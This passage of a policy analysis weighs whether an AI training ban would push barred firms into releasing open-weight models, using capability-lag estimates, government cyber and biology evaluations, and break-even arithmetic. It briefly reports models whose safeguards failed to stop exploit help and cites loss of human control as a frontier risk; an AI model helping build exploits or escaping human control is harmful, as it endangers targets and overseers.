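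The comparison requires agreement on what would have happened without the release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that such a baseline is often hard to establish, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with one. With a training ban, there are two reasonable baselines. A government that has already adopted a ban, and wants to know how dangerous a particular release would be, should compare it with a ban under which the firm publishes nothing. A government deciding whether to adopt a ban should compare the open models that would follow it with those that would appear without it, which is the comparison the displacement argument needs.

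The added risk also depends on which countries join the treaty. If China stayed out and its developers kept publishing open weights, American releases would add risk only if they were more capable than the Chinese models. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* reports that when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, only Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on one widely used index of general capability. By that measure, a release from any other American developer would have added little risk.

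If China did join, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek would be barred too, and barred firms would make most of the best open models. Comparing each release only with the one before would then understate the added risk, because five releases that each raise a dangerous capability by 3 points raise it by 15 in total. The *Framework* warns about such accumulation and recommends that developers periodically review the trend as well as the latest model.

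### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI measures general capability with an index that combines many benchmarks. In May 2026 it found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the lag at three months and about 7 points. Both lags are shorter than a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, which Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) cite in *Beyond the Binary*.

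Open models may be further behind in hacking, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests separately. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months. AISI had earlier measured six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. An October 2026 estimate on Epoch AI's research page, *Open-weight models*, puts GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The two organisations use different tests, so the October figure does not show that the gap has widened since July.

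An international report on research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) puts open models 3 to 12 months behind closed ones, depending on the capability. Some of this spread comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that is right, the gap that Epoch AI puts at four months could be closer to eight.

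All these figures are backward-looking. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes how long ago closed models were as good as today's open ones from how long open models will take to match today's closed ones. The second period is harder to estimate and matters more here, because a training ban would change how quickly open models could improve.

For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and Epoch AI scores it at 158. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released the same month, scores 152. If a ban had started then and led OpenAI to publish GPT-5.5's weights, the public would have gained 6 or 7 points immediately. Without a ban, open developers would probably have reached 158 within several months, so under a low compute limit the gain would have lasted only that long.

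Under a limit as high as 10²⁷ FLOP, premise 3 could hold for much longer. Epoch AI's rough estimates of training compute are 6.6×10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 and 5×10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, so firms could legally keep training models with that much compute. If the leading barred firms published each model when they finished it, open models would be about as good as anything outside the joint project, instead of several months behind as they are now. This gain in open models' capability would be smaller if the firms could not buy new chips, or if lost sales left them less money for training.

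### How fast a fixed limit would leak

A fixed limit permits more capable models as training methods improve. (Developers can also raise capability with extra computation at run time, which a limit on training does not count.) Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor *g* each year. A developer at the limit can then match a model trained today with *R* times the permitted compute after

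*t* = ln *R* / ln *g* years.

| Training compute of the model to be matched | 3-fold gain a year | 6-fold gain a year | 60-fold gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the limit | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.6 years |
| 40 times the limit | 3.4 years | 2.1 years | 0.9 years |
| 1,000 times the limit | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Scher and colleagues cite the threefold rate. The two faster rates are assumptions, included to show how much the result depends on the rate. At the threefold rate, governments would have about two years before a capability ten times over the limit became legal to build. At the sixtyfold rate, they would have about seven months, which is hardly enough time to negotiate a lower limit.

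Epoch AI's table shows large gains in performance per unit of training compute. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP to train and scored 126. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8×10²⁴ FLOP, just over a quarter as much, and scored 148.

It is much harder to derive an annual rate from such figures. Kimi K2.5 scored within 2 points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5 came out, with about an eleventh of its estimated compute. Most of this large apparent gain was a difference between developers, and that difference already existed when GPT-5 came out. Two weeks earlier, Alibaba had released an open model that took 4.8×10²⁴ FLOP and scored 146. Epoch AI also labels its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

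The ban could also slow progress in efficiency, because firms limited to 10²⁴ FLOP could not run the largest experiments and would benefit less from methods such as the transformer. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that such methods save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. But having little compute gives researchers a reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it.

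The leak weakens a ban, but it does not by itself support premise 3. Suppose training efficiency improves threefold a year with or without a ban, and a ban limits an open developer to 10²⁴ FLOP when it could have used 10²⁵. After two years, its models match one trained today with 9×10²⁴ FLOP. Without the ban, they would have matched one trained today with 9×10²⁵ FLOP. The ban still reduces the developer's effective compute by a factor of ten, and the reduction would be larger if its training runs would have grown without the ban.

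Displaced effort could change this result if it made efficiency improve faster. Barred firms might move their best engineers from large training runs to efficiency research and publish the results. If that doubled the rate of improvement from threefold to sixfold a year, the capped developer would take about 3.3 years to catch up with an uncapped one that stayed at 10²⁵ FLOP and still improved threefold a year. There is no evidence so far from AI developers that a restriction can double the rate, let alone keep it doubled for three years.

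### What outsiders would lose if the project kept its outputs private

Open developers may also depend on the outputs of closed models to train their own. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. If the joint project sold its best models only to vetted customers, or not at all, outsiders would lose access to the strongest models to distill.

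Epoch AI discusses the accusation while trying to work out how much distillation helps developers with little computing power. It estimates that MiniMax may have been able to collect 100 billion tokens, or word fragments, from Claude. Around 4 billion are enough to distill DeepSeek's R1 into another model. MiniMax could therefore have had plenty of data, but the token counts do not show how much that data improved its models.

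The clearest measurements come from models trained on R1's outputs. R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and scored 97.3 per cent on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and 71.5 per cent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. After training on R1's outputs, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3 and 62.1 per cent, and a version with 1.5 billion scored 83.9 and 33.8 per cent. Small models can evidently learn much of a larger model's skill at mathematics this way, but far less of its skill at science.

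Epoch AI calculates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed by a factor of several on the science questions and by a factor of hundreds or more on the mathematics. These savings differ too much to be a good guide to general capability. Another model, Olmo 3, beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as much data, but distillation was only one part of its training. From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed for broadly similar capability several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

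Others think distillation matters less for the best open models. Interconnects argues that it contributed at most a relatively small amount to Kimi K3, and credits Moonshot's work on data, algorithms, architecture and training environments. The two views may be compatible, because a method that helps a weak developer catch up may add little for one already near the frontier. Copying another model's answers also cannot fully replace the large-scale trial and error needed to train reasoning models.

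The formula for the leaking limit gives a rough idea of the effect on open models. If outsiders lost a fourfold saving in compute, they would need about 1.3 years to make it up through better methods if progress were threefold a year, or four months if it were sixtyfold. The fourfold figure is an assumption, consistent with Epoch AI's "several-fold". At the slower rate, guarding the project's outputs could delay open models by more than the present gap.

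However, the project would control only its own models. Other developers could still distill the models that barred firms kept selling, as well as any strong model that somebody published. DeepSeek, for example, released six smaller models distilled from R1 on the day it published R1. If a barred firm published a model as good as GPT-5.5, other open developers would have a teacher model that no company could withdraw. Outsiders would fall behind mainly on capabilities that only the project's newer models had.

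Secrecy would also slow the spread of ideas. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, led several other developers to build their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. In both cases, outsiders knew what the system could do and had some public information to work from. A joint project that published neither its results nor its methods would give outsiders less to copy.

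### What tests of recent open models have found

Premise 4 requires that greater capability helps people do harm. The evidence is strongest for hacking. For its July study, AISI gave models 70 short tasks, from exercises for people with some technical background to problems that usually need a decade of experience. GLM-5.2, published in June, performed about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier.

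AISI also tested whether models could complete an attack on a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was less than seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few such networks. The simulated networks also lack the active defenders and monitoring tools of a well-protected company, so attacking such a company would be harder.

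Open models can also make attacks cheaper. At advertised prices, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far as the others, but a low price matters to someone who wants to attack many targets. A newly released model could therefore add some risk even if it were no more capable than existing ones. The figures exclude labour and equipment, and AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its costs may have differed.

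The strongest closed models were well ahead of these open ones. In April 2026, AISI found that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had ever seen. It warned that its results did not predict whether open models would match them. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for cyberattacks when it came out, but that it was significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

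CAISI and AISI then tested Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) but fell far short of the leading American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping. On general benchmarks K3 was close to the best American models, so an open-weight release by a leading American developer that summer would have added much more to attackers' capabilities than to the general usefulness of open models. For premise 4, the gap in cyber capability matters more than the overall average.

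Open models already create considerable risk. Epoch AI reported in late October that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. A barred firm's model might do this faster or for less money, but withholding it would not take the ability away from anyone who has GLM-5.3.

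In biology, models score highly on tests, but those scores are weaker evidence about real attacks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Bengio and colleagues also report that models have outperformed such experts on some benchmarks relevant to biological and chemical misuse. But an attacker would also need materials, equipment and practical skill, which written tests do not measure.

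In 2025, OpenAI ran an early marginal-risk test in biology on gpt-oss-120B. It trained a version of the model for misuse, to estimate the worst that someone could do with it after release, and compared the results with other open and closed models. The best models, open and closed, came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance on practical biological knowledge. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* says OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities. Comparable open models already existed, so the addition on this test was probably small.

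That result has little bearing on a release today. Kimi K2.6 scores about 11 points higher than gpt-oss-120B on Epoch AI's general index, so both the models a firm might release and the ones already available have improved since. A firm would need to repeat the comparison for each new model.

A randomised trial could show more directly whether a model helps novices in a laboratory. Researchers would give some novices access to a model, give others only ordinary sources, and compare what the two groups achieved. One such laboratory trial appeared in 2026, but it used models from mid-2025. Nobody has yet run one with the best open models of late 2026.

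### Who gains most from a release

The comparison so far has treated attackers as one group and left out people who use open models for defence. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models. According to Commey, the models refused because the evidence contained real attack code. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own computers, which also kept the evidence private.

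Commey built a mathematical model of how quickly different groups can obtain a substitute when a developer withholds an AI model. Sophisticated adversaries, such as government agencies and organised criminals, might steal the weights, distill a hosted model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign release. Defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software, often lack those options. If defenders take longer to find a substitute, withholding the model delays them more than the adversaries it was meant to stop.

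In the model, each group acquires an adequate substitute at a constant annual rate, λ_S for sophisticated adversaries and λ_D for defenders. The average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's baseline rates, 0.95 and 0.70, are illustrative and do not come from data.

| While the developer withholds the model | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Annual acquisition rate | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Average wait for a substitute | 1.05 years | 1.43 years |
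| Chance of having a substitute within a year | 61% | 50% |
| Discounted time with a substitute | 2.09 years | 1.90 years |

The last row illustrates the first proposition. Commey counts future access for less than present access, using a discount rate ρ of 0.35 a year. A group's discounted time with a substitute is λ/[ρ(λ + ρ)]. Someone with access from the start would have 1/0.35, or 2.86 years. Under the proposition, withholding gives adversaries more discounted access than defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. With the baseline rates, the adversaries' advantage is about 0.18 years.

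The second proposition gives how much a release would add for each group by a given date. If the model has usefulness *q* for a group, immediate release adds *q* times the chance that the group would otherwise still have no substitute, or *q*e^(−λ*t*) after *t* years. With *q* set to 1 for both groups, release adds 0.39 for adversaries and 0.50 for defenders after one year. Defenders gain more because they would be more likely to lack a substitute.

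Commey says that neither proposition shows that the developer should publish. Both leave out opportunistic attackers, who have little money or skill and would not go looking for a substitute. Their acquisition rate is close to zero, so a release gives them nearly the full value of the model. Whether the release does more good than harm depends on how many of these attackers there are, how much damage each can do and how well defenders use their own access, since finding a flaw protects nobody until someone has written, tested and distributed a fix.

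The result can also change if the model is more useful for attack than defence. Commey's full set of baseline values puts the model's usefulness at 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. With those values, release adds more for adversaries during roughly the first seven months, and more for defenders after that. The second proposition would favour withholding if defenders found substitutes faster than adversaries. If adversaries find them at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, release adds about 3.7 times as much for adversaries after one year.

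Commey tried 2,048 combinations of values to test how far the ranking of four release policies depends on such assumptions. Keeping the model under the developer's control ranked first in 18.3 per cent of them. That share fell to 7.7 per cent with narrower ranges of values and rose to 32.3 per cent with wider ones. These percentages reflect the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities that a policy is right.

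A training ban would change the acquisition rates, because each rate sums several routes, including new open models from other developers. Suppose, as an invented example, that this route accounts for 0.35 of each group's annual rate and a strict ban closes it. The rates fall to 0.60 for adversaries and 0.35 for defenders. If a barred firm then publishes a model it finished before the ban, the release adds 0.55 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders after one year, compared with 0.39 and 0.50 at the original rates. A stricter ban would therefore make each release of an old frontier model matter more to both groups.

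## Weighing the added misuse risk and ways to reduce it

A ban could make the world safer overall even if a barred firm's release helped attackers. Premise 5 of the displacement argument is that the extra misuse risk would be large compared with the frontier risk the ban removes, and that governments could not cheaply prevent it. Nobody has measured either risk well enough to settle the comparison with data, but simple arithmetic can show how much extra misuse would cancel a ban's benefit.

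### The break-even point

Suppose a ban cuts the yearly chance of a frontier catastrophe, such as a permanent loss of control over AI, from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent. Suppose also that a misuse catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, would do a tenth as much harm. These numbers are invented. The yearly chance of a misuse catastrophe would then have to rise by 6 percentage points to cancel the 0.6-point reduction in frontier risk. If the two catastrophes were equally harmful, a rise of 0.6 points would be enough.

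In general, the break-even rise in the yearly chance of a misuse catastrophe is

(*f*₀ − *f*₁) / *h*,

where *f*₀ and *f*₁ are the yearly chances of a frontier catastrophe without and with the ban, and *h* is the harm of a misuse catastrophe as a fraction of the harm of a frontier one. The table assumes that the ban always removes 60 per cent of the frontier risk.

| Yearly frontier risk without the ban | With the ban | Break-even rise if misuse does a tenth of the harm | Break-even rise if the harms are equal |
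|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 30 points | 3 points |
| 1% | 0.4% | 6 points | 0.6 points |
| 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.6 points | 0.06 points |
| 0.01% | 0.004% | 0.06 points | 0.006 points |

A rise of 6 points means the displaced releases alone would cause about one additional misuse catastrophe every 17 years. People who put frontier risk at 1 per cent or more, and consider it much worse than misuse, will probably find displacement acceptable. Scher and colleagues go further, since they think humanity could recover from misuse but not from losing control, which implies a very small *h*. With a frontier risk of 1 per cent, any *h* below 0.006 gives a break-even rise of more than 100 points. A probability cannot rise that much, so no amount of misuse could cancel the gain.

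Someone who puts frontier risk at 0.01 per cent a year reaches the opposite conclusion. One extra misuse catastrophe in about 1,700 years would then outweigh the ban's benefit, and nobody could confidently rule out such a small increase. But this person hardly needs the displacement argument to oppose a ban, because the other drawbacks, such as the loss of useful AI, would probably outweigh such a small reduction in risk. The argument is most likely to change the minds of people between these positions, who think a ban without side effects would be worth having, but not by a wide margin.

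The table treats both changes in risk as equally long-lasting, which they may not be. Suppose the two catastrophes are equally harmful, and the open-weight releases that the ban prompts raise misuse risk by 2 points a year for two years, after which open developers would have caught up anyway. Over those two years, the ban adds more risk than it removes. If it keeps removing 0.6 points of frontier risk a year for ten years, however, it removes 6 points in total and adds only 4. If better training methods make its compute threshold useless after five years, it removes only 3 points, less than the 4 it adds.

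The comparison should use the net change in misuse risk, because a ban would also prevent some stronger models that attackers could otherwise have stolen or downloaded. If the open-weight releases caused by the ban add 3 points of risk and preventing the stronger models removes 1, the net increase is 2 points. The comparison should also include smaller harms. A thousand extra cyberattacks on hospitals and businesses would not be a catastrophe in this sense, but their combined damage could offset part of the ban's benefit.

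### Rejecting the ban or widening it

Displacement could be a reason to reject a ban, or a reason to extend the ban to whatever firms would do instead. People often confuse these conclusions, but rejecting a ban needs much stronger evidence. In the next example, which again uses invented numbers, a frontier catastrophe causes 1,000 units of harm and a misuse catastrophe causes 100. The last column is the yearly expected harm from both plus the burden of any rule on publishing weights.

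| Policy | Frontier harm | Misuse harm | Cost of the release rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| Release rule only | 10 | 1 | 1.5 | 12.5 |
| Training ban only | 4 | 9 | 0 | 13 |
| Training ban and release rule | 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 9.5 |

In this example, displacement is so large that the training ban alone does more harm than good, but the ban and the rule together give the best result. Someone who compares only the first and third rows would miss this and reject the ban. The combination would still beat having no ban as long as the rule's drawbacks came to less than 4 units. The rule isn't worth having on its own, so a government that rightly rejects such a rule today could have good reason to adopt one alongside a training ban. The naval powers reached a similar position in 1930, when they capped cruisers as well as battleships.

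A similar distinction was central to the argument over open weights in the summer of 2026. Responding to the industry's campaign against restrictions, Tech Policy Press's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agreed that banning open models was a terrible idea, but denied that this should exempt their developers from duties to reduce risk.

### The case for open weights

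Any rule on release would lose some of the benefits of open models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the companies' open letter of 24 July, describes these benefits. Start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced model without training one themselves or paying frontier prices for every task. Rival developers, cloud companies and chipmakers have to compete for these users' business. Customers can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model, and avoid depending on a single supplier.

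Others give more specific examples. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* discusses harnesses, the software that fits a model to a particular task such as writing code. The provider of a closed system will build only a few, whereas anyone can build one for an open model. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, mentions the analysis of sensitive data, regulated professional work and authorised security testing. Open models are also the most realistic way for many countries to have any AI they control. Gomes cites a count in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offered the chips that AI needs.

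The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but they argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that outside researchers can find flaws in a model they can inspect. Hugging Face's experience in July supports the first argument, since its staff could analyse the attack on their systems only with an open model.

Many of the signatories had a financial interest in the outcome. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, a company's business model helps predict its view, although OpenAI and Google signed despite offering mostly closed models. Financial interests are a reason to check the arguments, but they do not make the arguments wrong.

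The most serious objection to restricting open weights under a training ban is that a single body might hold the only advanced systems. Microsoft and the other signatories warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. A joint project would leave only one such point. Its managers could raise prices, favour some countries, or make a technical mistake that no outsider could detect. Capable open models would give outsiders some protection, because nobody can withdraw them and researchers could check the project's claims against systems they can study. Someone who fears the project more than attackers could therefore accept all the evidence on misuse and still oppose a release rule.

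### Development overseas and Anthropic's reply

The July letter also makes a displacement claim. The signatories warn that premature restrictions on open models could "drive innovation overseas", but they give no evidence in the letter. Just Security published a fuller version of the argument: most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to train frontier models, so they will build on open ones. If American developers stopped publishing them, these users would turn to Chinese models, and China's progress would probably not slow.

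This prediction concerns restrictions on release, so it does not support the claim that a training ban would cause more releases. It is an objection to restricting release as a remedy for displacement, and it is strongest when one country acts alone. Germany's Brokat grew partly because American export controls applied to its competitors but not to it. If China signed the same treaty as the United States, developers would have far fewer places to go. Gomes cites a 2025 estimate that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15 per cent. A limit on release is also conceivable in both countries. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported on the day of the letter that both governments had signalled plans to rein in open-weight models.

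Dario Amodei answered the letter in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*. He denied that the company had ever called for a ban and described open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He also argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed instead to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

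Amodei accepted much of what the signatories wrote about competition and customer control, but he did not share their confidence that wide access favours defenders. In biology, he fears that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even if all went well. He thinks tests of each model should settle such questions.

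Neither side wanted a general ban on open weights, so they differed mainly over what should happen before a release. The signatories wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". If harm shown in a test counts as demonstrated, they could accept much of Amodei's third measure. If the harm has to happen first, the rule would come too late for open weights, because people would already have copies that nobody could recall.

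### Hiring the teams and paying their investors

The joint project could reduce outside work on open models by hiring the people who would otherwise build them, much as Western governments paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research. If each employee cost $1 million a year, an invented but plausible figure for this field, employing 5,000 would cost $5 billion a year.

Contracting with a whole company would reduce misuse risk more than hiring the same number of engineers individually. When an engineer leaves for the project, the old employer can still release the weights of any model it has finished. A contract could require the company to keep those weights private while it works for the project. The company's staff would also stay together, which might appeal to people who dislike the idea of a government laboratory.

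Recruitment has a weakness, however, because the project could never hire everyone and about 200 people can build a strong open model. Those who stayed outside might also be the people most committed to open release. If the project put all its new staff on frontier training, it could advance faster and recreate some of the danger the ban was meant to reduce. It would be safer to have many of them test models or improve defences against cyberattacks.

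Staff are only part of the problem, because shareholders can still press a firm to earn what it can from its models. Governments could compensate shareholders or give them shares in the project, as the Intelsat-style plan partly does. Compensation would discourage publication more if it were paid over time and ended when the firm published its weights. Suppose a barred firm expects publishing to add $300 million a year in cloud sales. A single payment of $2 billion would make its owners richer but leave that incentive intact. A payment of $400 million a year that stopped on publication would make publishing unprofitable. Shares could work the same way if the firm forfeited them on release.

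Opponents could fairly call this paying a ransom. The firms most willing to publish dangerous models would have the strongest claim to payment, and entrepreneurs might start new firms to collect it. Governments could limit claims to firms that had a large model before the ban was announced, but then the payments would not discourage newcomers from publishing such models. Taxpayers might also object to compensating wealthy investors for a risky bet. Compensating them with shares in the project would cost less public money at first, but it would give investors a reason to defend the project's monopoly.

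### Access to the project's models

If the project sold good, monitored access to its models, fewer people would need an open substitute. Customers would worry mainly that they could lose this access. After Washington cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned American leaders about the damage they would do if they could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, but the more capable Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions.

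The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* compares America's control of the models to Iran's control of the Strait of Hormuz. The American Conservative's opinion article *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* argues that blocking legitimate foreign customers only sends them to competitors, and that alternative suppliers tend to last once they exist. A joint project would face the same distrust unless its treaty made access hard to withdraw. For example, members could require a long notice period and host guarded copies of the models in several countries.

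Selling access to the project's model creates a security risk, since outsiders could use its answers for distillation. It could also encourage the open-weight releases it is meant to prevent. In the earlier pricing example, a barred firm could charge at most 30 for its model when no better one was on sale, and 10 when the leader sold access. Cheap access would therefore remove two-thirds of what the firm could earn by keeping its weights private. Demand for open models would fall, but the firm would lose less by releasing one. A project that sells access on generous terms needs another way to stop firms from publishing their weights, such as a release rule or payments they would forfeit if they published.

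### Tests before publication

Governments could also require developers to pass safety tests before they publish weights. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes making market access for all models depend on tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system that lets developers release a model more openly the better they can demonstrate its safety. They suggest that national safety institutes set the standards, because formal international ones take too long. One method they recommend is the safety case, a document in which a developer makes precise claims about safety and supports them with evidence and argument.

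A common standard would stop each company from deciding by itself. Özcan and colleagues note that Anthropic flagged its Opus 4 model in 2025 as potentially carrying a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on combined benchmarks of general ability. Those benchmarks did not measure the dangers Anthropic was worried about, so R1 may have been safer, but no rule required anyone to check before DeepSeek released the weights.

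Under a training ban, the tiers could follow marginal risk. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a test of writing cyberattack tools. A developer would only have to notify the regulator before publishing a model that scored up to 60. Before publishing a model that scored between 60 and 70, the developer would give defenders several months of private access to fix the flaws it found. Any model that scored above 70 would remain a hosted service. Regulators would have to review the thresholds on a fixed schedule instead of raising them with every release, so that small increases did not accumulate.

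The tests would have to cover what an attacker could do after modifying the model, since further training can cheaply remove its safeguards. Even a careful tester could miss a method that someone discovers a year later, when nobody could fix the copies already in circulation. A regulator who took this seriously would leave a wide safety margin and therefore block some models that later turned out to be harmless.

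Critics worry mainly that large companies will use safety rules to keep out competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and others see a danger of this kind of regulatory capture. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking regulation that only it could easily comply with. A training ban would strengthen this concern, because the joint project would gain whenever a regulator blocked a competing model. The testers would therefore need to be independent of the project.

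Exempting small models would remove much of the burden on start-ups. Amodei supports such an exemption, and a system that tested only models near the legal limit would affect few developers. If the rules require testing for a closed model, they should also require it for an open model of equal capability, since an exemption for open models would give firms a reason to publish their weights. The rules could still set a higher passing standard for models whose weights the developer wants to release, because released weights can never be recalled.

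### What a release rule can enforce

A government could stop a company from publishing weights much more easily than it could stop people from sharing them afterwards. The company has an address, executives and assets, and under a training ban inspectors might already know what models it has. People who download the weights may live anywhere and can pass them on privately. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work only "at the right chokepoints". A release rule is most useful when it applies just before publication.

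Existing US export law is a poor basis for a rule controlling the publication of open weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the government rescinded before it took effect, left out open weights because, according to National Law Review, US export regulations do not apply to "published" software and technology. Lawmakers who wanted to control publication would have to change that exemption or pass a separate law.

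Export controls on open models would also be badly targeted. They would require developers to check every customer's identity, which, according to another Just Security article, would destroy the core of open access while doing little about domestic misuse. An attacker in the United States could download the weights as easily as before. A rule aimed at misuse should therefore depend on what the model can do and apply to both domestic and foreign releases.

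American courts might object to any licence for publication. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but thinks a licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. When the government licenses speech, American courts generally expect short deadlines for decisions and prompt review by a judge. Those requirements would limit how long testers could delay a release, so governments would need laboratories and agreed tests ready before the law took effect.

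In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, roughly a country's control over the technology it relies on. A total ban would be hardest on countries that have no frontier developer and would have to rent all their AI from abroad. A rule covering only the most capable models would let them keep most of what they use now, though it might prevent them from running the best systems themselves.

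China's October draft offers a practical way to restrict weights without restricting ordinary use. Shivam reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the restrictions would not cover access through websites, apps and APIs. Foreign customers could keep using a hosted model even if its developer could not obtain a licence to export the weights. One of the draft's tests is whether a model ranks in the world's top ten. This test would stay current without amendment, but it would always capture about ten models, however dangerous or harmless they were.

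According to ChinaTalk, the draft's registration requirement took effect on the day of the announcement and covered exports already in progress. No earlier revision of the list had included an interim system like this. A training ban could also require registration immediately, so that no firm had months to release its best finished model unnoticed. But registration only gives officials warning. To prevent a rush of releases, governments would also have to forbid the largest ones while they negotiated, and keep the drafting secret until that rule was in force.

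If a developer released weights anyway, authorities could fine it and tell model-hosting websites to remove the files. This would slow the spread among casual users but would not retrieve copies already made. A release rule works almost entirely by deterring the original publisher, so it would be weakest against a bankrupt firm or an employee who leaks the weights anonymously. Rules on how firms store weights, and on who may buy them from a failed company, would partly address these cases.

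### Hosting and chips

Governments could also restrict the computers that run open models. This could be effective for the largest models, because few individuals own the 64 linked chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3, and most would rent them from a cloud company. Cloud companies could verify customers' identities, look for signs of large-scale abuse and refuse to host models that had failed a safety test. They would have a financial reason to take these steps if governments made them liable for running prohibited models.

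Gomes would build some of this control into the chips. In one version, a chip would produce a cryptographic record, or attestation, that lets an inspector verify what the chip is running. Chips that did not produce this record could do only a limited amount of work. This would preserve more of the value of openness than a release rule, at least for people with access to approved hardware.

Such a system would take years to introduce, because chips already in use lack the feature. It would also give governments or chipmakers a powerful means of surveillance. Gomes lists older hardware and the protection of civil liberties among the problems designers would have to solve. A company that runs an open model locally to keep medical or legal records private would reasonably want proof that the attestation revealed nothing about those records.

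Smuggling would be another problem. Gomes describes a network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before American authorities broke it up. At the price Scher and colleagues use for an H100, $160 million would buy about 5,000 chips, enough by Moonshot's recommendation to run nearly 80 copies of Kimi K3, and an attacker might need only one. Chip controls are therefore far better at restricting large-scale training, which takes many thousands of chips for weeks, than at stopping a well-funded group from running a finished model.

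The amount of hardware needed for a given level of capability also keeps falling. Gomes cites a finding that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. If the number of chips needed to match Kimi K3 halved every year, a single chip would be enough after six years, and users would no longer need a cloud company to run a model that capable. Control over hosting could delay misuse of the largest open models for a few years, but a government that relied on it alone would have to expect people to run equally capable models at home later.
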